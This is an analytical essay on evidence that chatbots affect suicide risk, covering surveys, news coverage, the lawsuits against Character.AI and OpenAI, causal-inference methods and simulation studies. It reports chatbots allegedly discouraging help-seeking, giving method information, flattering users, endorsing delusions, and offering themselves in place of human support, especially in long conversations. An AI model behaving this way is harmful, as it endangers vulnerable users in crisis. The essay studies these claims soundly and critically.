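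None of these trials had self-harm as its main outcome, and people at high risk of suicide are the hardest to include. If researchers exclude them for safety, as Uhls and colleagues did in their trial of *13 Reasons Why*, the results won't apply to those most at risk. Researchers who do include them must step in when someone is in danger. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a generative chatbot that screens its users for suicidal thoughts and passes those at risk to human clinicians. The study was not a randomized trial, so it cannot show whether screening and referral reduced self-harm.

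A system like this could make it safer to include suicidal people in a trial, but the trial would then measure the effect of a chatbot monitored by clinicians. People who confide in an ordinary chatbot usually have no clinician watching. A favourable result would support adding human help to chatbots, but it would be much weaker evidence about the effects of chatbots without that help.

### Thirty people who credited a chatbot

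The most widely cited evidence that chatbots prevent suicide is a survey of more than 1,000 students who used the companion app Replika. Miers and Yeh, in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, report that 30 of the students said Replika had helped them avoid suicide. They use the survey to argue that strict liability laws would make chatbots less helpful. The students used a version of Replika based on GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's.

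The 30 users said Replika halted their suicidal thoughts, which does not mean it prevented 30 deaths. Suicidal thoughts come and go, and most people who have them survive. In the US, 5.2% of adults report serious suicidal thoughts, and about 14 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. Even if every death came from the group with such thoughts, roughly one in 370 of them would die by suicide in a year. At that rate, fewer than 0.1 deaths would be expected among 30 people. If all 30 were at the much higher risk in Litman's estimate, about one would die over a couple of years. Replika may have saved someone, but the number of deaths it prevented in this group is probably very small.

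Relief from suicidal thoughts is valuable even if it prevents no deaths, and users' accounts are evidence that a chatbot can provide it, because people know things about their own crises that questionnaires don't record. An account is more convincing if the person had already decided to act, changed their mind during the conversation and can explain why. But like the callers who credited the 988 line, these users can't be sure what would have happened otherwise. Zuromski and colleagues also suggest that people who find a chatbot helpful might delay seeking other help.

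Anyone who accepts these accounts should give similar weight to people who say a chatbot made them worse, such as the three Nigerian patients. People in either group may overstate a chatbot's effect because they feel grateful to it or hurt by it.

The sample also favours good outcomes, because users who had a bad experience may have deleted the app before the survey, and users who died could not answer it. Comparing the 30 accounts of being helped with the deaths that families have blamed on chatbots cannot give a net effect, since the accounts come from survivors and the deaths come to light through relatives and lawyers. Neither source includes the much larger number of users whose conversations made no difference.

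## Deaths blamed on chatbots

Most deaths that people have linked to chatbots became public because a family went to a lawyer or a reporter. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon) examines 71 news articles published between September 2025 and January 2026, each describing a specific person whose mental health had worsened sharply around the time they used a chatbot. The articles covered 36 cases. An outcome was recorded for 61 articles, most often a suicide (35 articles) or a stay in a psychiatric hospital (12).

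These figures count articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered counts ten times. The paper's abstract calls the 61 articles "cases", although the review found only 36 cases. Nineteen of the 21 articles about minors described a death, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults. Editors may be more likely to run a story about a child who died than about one who recovered, so this difference doesn't mean chatbots are more dangerous to children.

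Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles. Eight relied on relatives' accounts, seven on lawsuits and only one on police or medical records. More than half of the 71 articles didn't say whether the person had a history of mental illness, and only four mentioned any explanation besides the chatbot. Readers would need this information to judge what might have happened without the chatbot. Chung and colleagues did not check the articles against court or medical records, and they say that media reports cannot establish causation.

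### Garcia and Raine

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son in Florida. She also sued its two founders and Google. In a motion published with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order re Petition for Coordination* (2026), her lawyers describe the suit as the first of its kind against an AI company in the United States.

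Garcia alleged that the company had designed its characters to make young users emotionally dependent, and that the app did too little when her son wrote about suicide. The companies argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covers what a chatbot writes. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument and let most of the claims proceed. The judge, ruling early in the case, left open whether a chatbot's output counts as speech.

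In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide whether Character.AI contributed to the boy's death. The settlement is weak evidence either way because, as Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* points out, companies often settle such suits to keep their names out of headlines about suicide.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They brought claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which makes a company liable for a defective product even if the company was not careless (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). Their lawyers say that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from seeking help and gave him information about a method of suicide. OpenAI replied in November that Adam's misuse of the platform had caused his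 actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*).

According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*, OpenAI also argued in its defence that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to crisis help more than 100 times and that he had risk factors before he used it. The company invoked Section 230 as well, a law that protects online services from liability for what other people post.

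Either side could cite the 100 crisis messages. ChatGPT repeatedly pointed him towards help, but it must also have repeatedly detected danger, which makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen the risk.

### The coordinated cases in California

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. According to Fortune (2025), they concerned six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree with users. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) adds that plaintiffs allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts.

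In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court grouped 12 cases as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* so that one judge could manage them. Five of the eight cases in the original motion concern a death, and the people who died were aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported grouping the cases and Matthew Raine opposed it. The court then paused all 12 cases, including the Raines', until a new judge took over.

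*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reported that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number at 33 on 1 December, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from strict product liability, though families could still try to prove negligence.

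State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states followed in October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that its products were safe. Because that charge concerns what OpenAI told the public, the states generally don't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

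### How many users would die by suicide anyway

The number of cases means little without an estimate of how many chatbot users would die by suicide if chatbots had no effect. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The World Health Organization estimates that there were about 727,000 suicides in 2021, or roughly 9 per 100,000 people, slightly below the older figure of 10 used earlier. If users died at that rate, the number of suicides among them in a year would be

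1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000.

This assumes that users have the same risk as the world's population and that the same 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT throughout the year. But users differ from the general population in age, income and country, and more people use ChatGPT over a year than in any single week. If users' suicide rate were half the world average, the expected number would be 54,000. At the American rate of about 14 per 100,000, it would be 168,000. Users of other chatbots would add to any of these totals.

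A few dozen known cases are therefore compatible with almost any effect of chatbots on suicide. If chatbots prevented 5% of the 108,000 deaths, 102,600 users would still die by suicide in a year, and if they caused 5% more, 113,400 would. Reporters could find 36 distressing cases either way.

The same problem remains if we count only people who had discussed suicide with a chatbot. About 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week may send messages that show signs of planning or intending suicide. If they died at the rate used earlier for people with serious suicidal thoughts, one in 370 a year, about 4,900 would die within a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. The true number is probably higher, because planning suicide is more dangerous than thinking about it and different people send such messages each week. So there are probably thousands of transcripts of conversations about suicide between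 ChatGPT and people who later died, whatever influence ChatGPT has.

Defenders of chatbots can't use the case count to show that the risk of harm is low, either. Nobody knows what share of harmful cases becomes public, so dividing 36 public cases by a billion users doesn't measure that risk.

An increase in cases is just as hard to interpret. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a count of incidents depends on how often people report harm, how much they use the technology and how often each use does harm. They searched a public database for American conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 concerned individual people, while three were safety tests and three described many users at once.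 Depending on how they counted the entries, the 2025 total ranged from about 10,000 to 110,000 conversations. Use was also growing. The families' lawyers note that ChatGPT gained more than 200 million weekly users between March and August 2025.

### From a rate ratio to a single death

Suppose that researchers did have a reliable rate ratio for chatbots. Lawyers would want to know how likely it was that a chatbot had caused one particular user's death. The usual starting point is the excess fraction, the share of cases among exposed people that exceeds the number expected without exposure. If RR is the rate ratio, the excess fraction is

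(RR − 1) ÷ RR.

| Rate ratio | Deaths for every 100 expected | Excess deaths | Excess fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 | 113 | 13 | 11.5% |
| 1.30 | 130 | 30 | 23% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |

The ratios of 1.13 and 1.30 come from research on celebrity suicides, and nobody has an equivalent figure for chatbots. A lawyer who said there was an 11.5% chance that ChatGPT had caused a death would be applying a figure for celebrity suicides to chatbots.

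Plaintiffs in a civil case must show that their claim is more likely true than not. Some American courts have therefore required a rate ratio above 2 in cases about drugs and chemicals, because the excess fraction then exceeds 50%. Under that rule, population figures alone could not prove that a celebrity's suicide had led to a particular person's death, even though they imply that 13 of every 113 deaths would not have happened without it.

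The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the 1980s that this rule is mistaken. The excess fraction reflects only the net change in deaths, so it need not equal the probability that the exposure caused a death. If 100 deaths would occur without chatbots, and chatbots prevent 20 of them but cause 33 others, there are 113 deaths. The excess fraction is 11.5% (13 of the 113), but chatbots caused 29% (33 of the 113). The same problem arises if chatbots reduce deaths overall. If they prevented 30 deaths and caused 10, the total would fall to 80, and one death in eight would still be due to a chatbot.

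Timing causes a similar problem. An exposure may hasten a death that would have happened later the same year, which leaves the yearly total unchanged. An exposure could have hastened all 113 deaths while adding only 13 to the count. If a study is unbiased, the excess fraction is therefore only a minimum for the average probability of causation among the exposed people who died, and the true average could be much higher.

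The probability for one person can also be lower than the excess fraction, because people react differently. After celebrity suicides in South Korea, suicides rose by 34% among people under 30 and did not rise among those over 70. The excess fraction is therefore about 25% for the younger group and roughly zero for the older one, and people within each group also differ. A court considering the death of a teenager who confided in a chatbot for months would learn little from an average that included people who used it for practical tasks such as finding recipes.

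### What courts and coroners ask

Courts usually begin by asking whether the particular person would have been harmed without the defendant's conduct, a test called but-for causation. California juries instead decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning more than a remote or trivial factor but not necessarily the only cause. The two tests usually give the same answer, because California's standard jury instruction generally excludes conduct if the same harm would have happened without it.

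English coroners use a looser test, as the inquest into Molly Russell's death showed. Molly died at 14 in November 2017. In her last six months she saved, liked or shared about 16,300 Instagram posts, some 2,100 of which concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. In September 2022 the senior coroner, Andrew Walker, found that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He thought the content had likely contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

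| Test | What the decision-maker asks | Can something count as a cause if the person would have died anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Would the person have lived without it? | No |
| Substantial factor (California) | Was its contribution more than remote or trivial? | Usually not |
| Coroner's test (England and Wales) | Did it probably contribute more than minimally? | Possibly |

Walker's finding shows that an official can treat online content as one of several causes of a death. But he did not have to decide whether Molly would have lived if she had never seen the posts, and an English coroner may not rule on civil liability, so the finding alone would not have won her family a lawsuit in California.

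American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, so someone else's negligence does not count as its legal cause. They make exceptions, for instance when the defendant's conduct left the person unable to resist the impulse. OpenAI similarly attributes the outcome to the user when it argues misuse. The families answer that OpenAI could foresee such conversations and should have designed ChatGPT to handle them.

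A death can have several but-for causes, so a defendant can't rule out the chatbot just by pointing to depression or trouble at home. If a teenager would have lived had either the trouble at home or the chatbot been absent, both caused the death. A plaintiff would also be wrong to dismiss evidence about other causes, because it helps jurors judge whether the person would have died anyway. In teenagers' lawsuits against social media companies, the two sides are already arguing over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*.

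A man who used ChatGPT killed his mother and then died by suicide. Daily Journal (2026) reports that a state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, while a federal case focuses on whether it contributed to the suicide. In April 2026 the federal judge refused to pause the federal case because he doubted that the state case would settle all of its issues. Jurors in the two cases could read the same conversations and reasonably reach different conclusions about the two deaths.

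### What a transcript can add

Phillips could never show that the people who died after a front-page suicide had read the story. A chatbot's transcript records what the user saw and often when, to the minute. It can show whether the user or the chatbot mentioned suicide first, whether the chatbot offered help and how the user responded. It may also contain things nobody else knew. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told a chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend.

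Some exchanges would be much stronger evidence than others. If a user wrote that they were about to tell their mother, the chatbot advised against it and the user then stayed silent, the transcript would show a specific moment when events might have gone differently. A jury could then consider what the mother would probably have done. If the chatbot had merely failed to be comforting, the jury would have much less evidence for judging what would otherwise have happened.

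But a transcript cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. The woman in Chatterjee's article might have confided in a friend, or she might have told nobody. Transcripts are also incomplete, because people leave things out, test a chatbot's reactions or write fiction with it, and because transcripts don't show what else influenced them.

The public usually sees only the parts of a transcript that one side has chosen. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026. Habib said two words about living a good life appeared 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. That count is good evidence of what the boy and ChatGPT discussed, but not of how the discussions affected him. In the Raine case, OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public cannot compare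 them with the quoted excerpts.

Anyone who reads a chatbot transcript after the user's death already knows the outcome. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who were told how an event turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely than people who weren't told. This hindsight bias can make an ambiguous message look like an obvious warning.

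A rough calculation shows how misleading this can be. Of the 1.8 million users in the earlier example, about 4,900 would die within a year. Suppose 80% of them had sent a certain kind of message, compared with only 10% of the other users. The message would appear in most of the transcripts that reached a court. But of all the people who sent it, about 3,900 would have died and nearly 180,000 would have lived, a death rate of only about 2%. Lawyers and journalists rarely see the messages of those who lived.

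A chatbot should respond carefully even to the kind of message that precedes a death only 2% of the time, just as a doctor should investigate a symptom that is usually harmless. To judge the replies fairly, reviewers could read conversations with similar users who lived and who died, without knowing which users had died.

### The families' case and the case against a single cause

The families do not have to show that a chatbot was the only cause of a death. Courts generally do not let defendants escape liability because a victim was unusually vulnerable, so a user's depression does not excuse a company whose product made the depression fatal. The lawyers in the coordinated cases also say that particular design choices encouraged users to depend on ChatGPT: it remembered intimate details, imitated human empathy, agreed with users too readily and was available at any hour. If OpenAI could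 have changed these features at little cost, the families have a serious argument for negligence, even though nobody can predict which user will die.

The death of Habib's son may be the hardest to explain by earlier illness. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family in its lawsuit, says that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. It also says that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations that persuaded him that life was suffering. In the San Francisco Focal's slightly different account of the lawsuit, the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about a Roman philosopher. The absence of a known problem is some evidence that he would not have died without ChatGPT, but it is not conclusive because people often hide suicidal thoughts.

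Clinicians have good reasons to take such cases seriously before population figures exist. Chung and colleagues note that doctors often discover rare harms through individual reports rather than trials. Trials of mental health chatbots have not systematically monitored adverse events, so they could easily miss a harm that affects one user in 100,000. The researchers think the similarity of the stories points to a credible risk, although the stories could also be similar because reporters and lawyers look for cases that fit a familiar pattern.

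The best argument against blaming chatbots is that nobody understands suicide well enough to assign blame so confidently. Techdirt's article describes the psychiatrist Igor Galynker, who lost three patients to suicide in nearly 40 years. None of them had told him they intended to harm themselves. The article also cites a review which found that about half of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. Many people in distress now turn to chatbots to talk, so we should expect some to have done so before they died. Blaming the software may also distract from poor access to mental health care. The article acknowledges that some replies could make a crisis worse, but finds no evidence that the crisis would have disappeared without them.

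That argument counts against certainty on both sides, because if experts cannot tell which patients will die, OpenAI cannot be sure that a particular user would have died without ChatGPT. A death that nobody could predict can still be explained afterwards, just as investigators can find that a crashed car's brakes had failed. Explaining a suicide is harder because, while engineers know how brakes work, nobody can say reliably what a different reply would have done for a suicidal person. OpenAI has asked people to reserve judgment until the facts come out in court, because early filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That is reasonable advice about individual deaths, and it applies equally to OpenAI's account of them.

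### News of these deaths as an exposure

News of a suicide blamed on a chatbot could itself have a Werther effect. Much of the coverage doesn't follow the guidelines meant to prevent this. Only 18 of the 71 articles that Chung and colleagues studied included crisis resources, and 29 had alarmist headlines. An article that blames only the chatbot presents suicide as having a single cause. Some reports also quote messages about methods. Young readers who confide in the same chatbot may easily identify with the person who died.

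Nobody has measured the effect of this coverage. The 13% rise after celebrity suicides probably overstates it, because most of the people in these stories were unknown to the public. The evidence on ordinary reports is too imprecise to show whether they cause harm.

The coverage also makes later cases harder to interpret. If someone reads about one of these deaths, discusses it with a chatbot and then dies, their family may blame the chatbot even though the article also played a part. News of a lawsuit may lead other bereaved families to search a relative's phone, which would bring more cases to light even if the number of deaths had not changed.

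## Where a conversation differs from a broadcast

Researchers studying *13 Reasons Why* knew when Netflix released it and what the last episode showed. They could also assume that a rise in self-harm had not prompted the release. Studies of celebrity suicides have much the same advantages, but studies of chatbots have none of them.

### One date, one story, one version

An interrupted time series works best when an exposure arrives suddenly, as *13 Reasons Why* did. ChatGPT's audience has grown over several years, so any effect on suicides will also appear slowly, and a forecasting model will include it in the trend. The United States has about 4,200 suicides a month. If chatbots raised that number by 3%, spread evenly over three years, the monthly total would rise by only three or four deaths each month, while chance alone moves it by about 127 either way.

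A difference-in-differences analysis of groups that adopted chatbots at different speeds would not solve this problem. Some groups may have adopted them faster because they were already becoming lonelier or more distressed, which would violate the parallel trends assumption.

Everyone who finished *13 Reasons Why* saw the same last episode, whereas a chatbot's replies depend on who is writing and what they want. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, tested this by having a language model play 30 kinds of user, each with one of five psychological vulnerabilities and one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance. Another model scored nine chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 for concerning behaviour. Scores were highest for users with signs of psychosis or mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive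 disorder. But even users with obsessive-compulsive disorder tended to get concerning replies if they wanted to depend on the chatbot or sought help with something risky.

This variety undermines an assumption that epidemiologists call consistency. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) defines it as the assumption that what happened to an exposed person is what would have happened if someone had assigned them the exposure. That makes sense only if the exposure is specific enough to assign, and "using a chatbot" could mean asking for a recipe or talking about dying for a month. Researchers can still calculate an average effect, but it will depend on the mix of uses. Suppose that all users start with equal risk, that 30% of them confide in a chatbot, and that confiding raises their risk by 10% while other uses do nothing. The average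 rise is 3%. If the share who confide doubles and the chatbot's replies stay the same, the average rise becomes 6%.

However, a chatbot's replies change when companies update the model, whereas Netflix left the scene of Hannah's death in *13 Reasons Why* in place for two years. Of the 17 chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested in September 2026, six were released that month. The team also compared five chatbots with their previous versions, and each newer version stopped recommending outside help sooner after a user refused it. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that newer models generally behaved less concerningly than older ones, except for Grok. Researchers running a year-long study therefore can't assume that participants used the same product throughout, or that each update made it safer in every respect.

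### Distress as a cause and a result

Distress leads people to use chatbots, which is confounding by indication. When people use a chatbot repeatedly, distress can also result from earlier conversations:

conversation in week 1 → distress in week 2 → conversation in week 2

Researchers need to adjust for distress in week 2 because it affects both the later risk of self-harm and what the user writes in the second conversation, and therefore how the chatbot replies. But the first conversation may have done harm or good by changing that distress, and adjusting for it removes that part of the first conversation's effect.

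In a hypothetical group of 4,000 people, a randomly chosen half confide in a chatbot in week 1. These conversations raise the share in distress in week 2 to 40%, compared with 20% in the other half. In week 2, 75% of the people in distress and 25% of everyone else confide in a chatbot, but the week 2 conversations have no effect. A month later, 20% of those who were in distress in week 2 have suicidal thoughts, compared with 5% of the rest.

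If all 4,000 had used the chatbot in both weeks, 11% would have had suicidal thoughts, compared with 8% if nobody had used it. The true ratio is therefore about 1.4, but the usual methods produce different estimates.

| Analysis | Suicidal thoughts, chatbot used in both weeks | Suicidal thoughts, chatbot used in neither week | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 15.0% | 6.2% | 2.4 |
| Adjusted for distress in week 2 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1.0 |
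| Weighted by the probability of each choice | 11.0% | 8.0% | 1.4 |

The simple comparison overstates the harm because distressed people were more likely to use the chatbot again. The adjusted analysis shows none of the harm because it compares people who were equally distressed in week 2, and the first conversation caused harm by making more people distressed.

Adjusting for distress in week 2 can also make a harmful chatbot look protective. Some people are distressed because of the first conversation, and others because of something the researchers did not record, such as losing a job. Among equally distressed people, those who hadn't used the chatbot are more likely to have lost a job. If job loss also raises the risk of self-harm in ways other than through distress, the non-users will do worse, and the chatbot will seem to have helped the users.

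The weighted analysis in the table uses a marginal structural model, a method that Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, introduced to a wide readership. The model itself is an equation for how risk would change if researchers could set everyone's exposure. A simple version is

log odds of the outcome = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × weeks of use,

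where β<sub>1</sub> is the effect of one more week of use. Distress does not appear in the equation. Researchers use it instead to calculate a weight for each person:

weight = 1 ÷ P(choice in week 1) × 1 ÷ P(choice in week 2, given earlier use and distress).

In a study like Perlis and colleagues', researchers can give each person a single weight based on how they were at the start. When people choose repeatedly whether to use the chatbot, researchers multiply the weight by a new factor at each choice. In the example, everyone had the same chance of using it in week 1, so only the second factor matters. The 600 distressed people who used the chatbot in both weeks had a 75% chance of using it again, so they count as 800 (600 / 0.75). The 300 people not in distress who did the same had a 25% chance, so they count as 1,200 (300 / 0.25). Of these 2,000 weighted people, 40% are in distress, which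 is the share that the first conversation produced. The weights remove the influence of distress on the second choice without removing the distress that the first conversation caused.

Ordinary methods can get the direction of an effect wrong. Shinozaki and Suzuki illustrate this with an invented cohort in which the risk of the outcome would be 48% if everyone had the exposure at both times and 66% if nobody had it at either. A simple comparison gives 51% and 39% instead, which makes a protective exposure look harmful. Ordinary adjustment gives 59% for both, which hides the effect.

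Something similar happened with real patients. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, followed 2,178 men with HIV, 1,296 of whom took the drug zidovudine. Men were more likely to start it when their count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, was low, and the drug then affected the count. Men taking zidovudine died at 3.6 times the rate of the others. Adjusting for their health at the start of the study reduced the ratio to 2.3. A marginal structural model that also used later CD4 counts gave 0.7 (95% interval 0.6 to 1.0), which suggests that the drug probably lowered the death rate.

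Depression can create the same problem. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* describes this in research on antidepressants in pregnancy, where earlier treatment affects symptoms and those symptoms influence later treatment. The review *Causal models adjusting for time-varying confounding* found 432 studies that applied methods of this kind to real data, only 10% of which concerned mental health.

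Marginal structural models would still be hard to use in studies of chatbots. They require researchers to measure everything that influences both the decision to use a chatbot and the outcome, each time the decision arises. A survey every few months would miss how distressed someone was just before they opened the app.

Some people in each situation must also have gone without the exposure. Robins and colleagues warn against using these models when everyone in a particular state receives the same treatment. In Nepal and colleagues' tests, the chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply to 99.7% of disclosures of suicidal thoughts. If real conversations are similar, almost everyone who discloses suicidal thoughts gets a referral, so researchers couldn't estimate its effect. They would have a better chance of studying what happens after a refusal, when chatbots behave very differently.

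Long records also produce extreme weights. Someone who had an 80% chance of making the choice they made on each of 30 days would count as about 800 people. Researchers can reduce this problem by replacing the 1 in each fraction with the probability of the same choice, estimated without accounting for changes in distress. But a few unusual users may still dominate the result.

Finally, these models can't show whether a conversation does more good on a bad day than on an ordinary one. This limitation matters because a chatbot that is harmless on most days might still fail someone in a crisis. Robins and colleagues recommend structural nested models instead for effects that depend on a person's changing condition.

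### Routes other than imitation

Researchers usually explain media contagion as the result of people identifying with someone who died. A conversation with a chatbot rarely involves such a person, unless a companion app plays a suicidal character or the user brings up a real death. But a chatbot could affect a user's risk in at least five other ways, each of which could raise or lower it.

| Route | How it could raise risk | How it could lower risk |
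|---|---|---|
| Validation | Agreeing that a situation is hopeless | Helping someone feel understood |
| Information | Giving details of a method | Explaining treatment or where to find it |
| Isolation or contact | Taking the place of friends | Encouraging someone to confide in a friend |
| Delay | Postponing treatment | Keeping someone talking through the worst hours |
| Referral | Leaving someone feeling dismissed | Getting someone to a crisis line |

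Timing and a match of method, two of the four signs of a causal effect in the celebrity studies, remain useful for chatbots, but both are weaker. Self-harm should still come after a conversation that caused it. But in South Korea, suicides were at their normal level in the ten days before a celebrity's death, whereas a chatbot user's risk may already be rising before a conversation, because growing distress is a reason to start one. A rise afterwards could therefore continue the earlier one. If a chatbot harmed someone by isolating them, the effect might also take months to appear, and no single conversation would mark its beginning.

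If a person used a method that a chatbot had discussed with them, that could be evidence that the chatbot's information contributed to the harm. The evidence would be strongest if the chatbot had introduced a method the user had never mentioned, and much weaker if the user had asked about a method they had already chosen. Comparing methods would not detect harm through validation, isolation or delay, because these would not favour any particular method.

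Even in media research, the amount of exposure was uncertain evidence of causation. It is less useful for chatbots because people may send more messages when they feel worse. Media researchers could also compare the person whose death was reported with those who died later, but chatbot conversations have no obvious equivalent. Researchers could check whether harm was greatest among users whose vulnerabilities a chatbot tended to reinforce, but those users would probably harm themselves more often even without the chatbot.

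### What happens in long conversations

Several experiments have looked for these routes in long conversations rather than auditing single replies. They can show how a chatbot might affect someone, but none measured self-harm.

In the 810 simulated conversations that Weilnhammer and colleagues ran, replies became more concerning as the conversations went on. The rise was steepest for users with signs of mania or psychosis and more gradual for those with depression. The study's design may explain part of the rise. The model simulating the user was instructed to provoke a failure and could end the conversation once it got one, so conversations tended to end just after a failure. The automatic scores are also uncertain. When 27 clinicians rated some of the replies, their ratings correlated at only 0.49 with the automatic scores and 0.41 with one another.

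The researchers then tested whether a concerning reply made later ones worse. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was also safer than in an unchanged copy of the conversation, and a difference of about 0.4 points remained over the five turns they followed. This is good evidence that replies have lasting effects on a simulated conversation, although the judging model could see the safer reply when it scored the later ones. It also means researchers can't treat each reply as a separate exposure.

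*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots that gradually begin to give too much reassurance, imply that they are responsible for the user or act like a clinician. Chatbots also give way under sustained pressure on other subjects. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), which did not concern suicide, at least 85% of first replies were safe, but only 15% to 44% were safe about 100 messages later.

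Longer conversations do not always go worse. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 2,160 scenarios in which a user's condition deteriorated in stages. Another model judged whether each reply would improve or worsen the situation. GPT-5's replies were judged helpful 76% of the time at the earliest stage and 93% of the time at the fourth. A model popular for role-play stayed at about 26% across those stages.

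These results probably differ more because of the simulated users than because of the length of the conversations. Weilnhammer's users adapted to each reply and tried to draw the chatbot into a mistake. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues made the danger increasingly obvious and wrote all the user's messages in advance, so a bad reply could not make the user's next message worse. Their judging model also saw each reply without the earlier conversation, so it could easily have missed harm that built up gradually. Their results suggest that chatbots may do worst at the first subtle signs of trouble, before a user mentions suicide.

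The best evidence that users and chatbots influence each other comes from research on delusions. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) ran 300 simulations with GPT-4o-mini. Paranoia in the simulated user's messages increased paranoia in the chatbot's replies, and vice versa.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) studied 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the data much better than one in which chatbots had no influence on users. A user's delusional message had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's replies, while the chatbot's messages had a weaker but longer effect on the user. The chatbot's own earlier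 messages had the largest effect, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion.

In this study, "influence" means that one message helps to predict a later one. If someone sleeps badly for a week and becomes more delusional, both the person and the chatbot may write more delusional messages even if the chatbot has no effect on the person. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that a cause must come before its effect, but that coming first does not prove causation. All 19 people in the study had experienced delusions, and many came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. Researchers therefore can't tell from these logs how often such loops occur, or whether suicidal thoughts develop in the same way.

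In Nepal and colleagues' experiment, the chatbots that stopped recommending outside help soonest after the user refused it were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). If real users accepted this offer, some might rely on the chatbot instead of other people. Others might stay in a conversation they would have left if the chatbot had kept repeating a phone number.

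Chatbots that recommended help did not always check on the user's safety. After the simulated user changed the subject to medieval history, Gemini 3.7 Flash recommended help again in 99.3% of conversations but asked about safety in 0.7% of its replies. GPT-5.6 Luna asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies. The simulated user refused in the same words whatever the chatbot said, so the study can't show whether a different reply would have changed anyone's mind.

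### Exact records and partial precedents

Chat logs give researchers an exact record of each person's exposure, which media studies never had. Researchers can also search these logs on a large scale, as Stamatis and colleagues did with 20,000 conversations.

The logs may also reduce confounding, at least in studies of replies. A user's distress can affect a chatbot's replies only through what the user has written and whatever else the company's software supplies, such as notes from earlier conversations. A complete log would therefore contain most of the factors that influenced both the reply and the user's later risk. Chance also affects the wording of replies, so similar users sometimes get different answers for reasons unrelated to their distress.

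This advantage does not extend to the decision to open the chatbot, which may depend on things nobody recorded. Long conversations are also rarely similar enough to compare, and a log does not show whether the user later harmed themselves.

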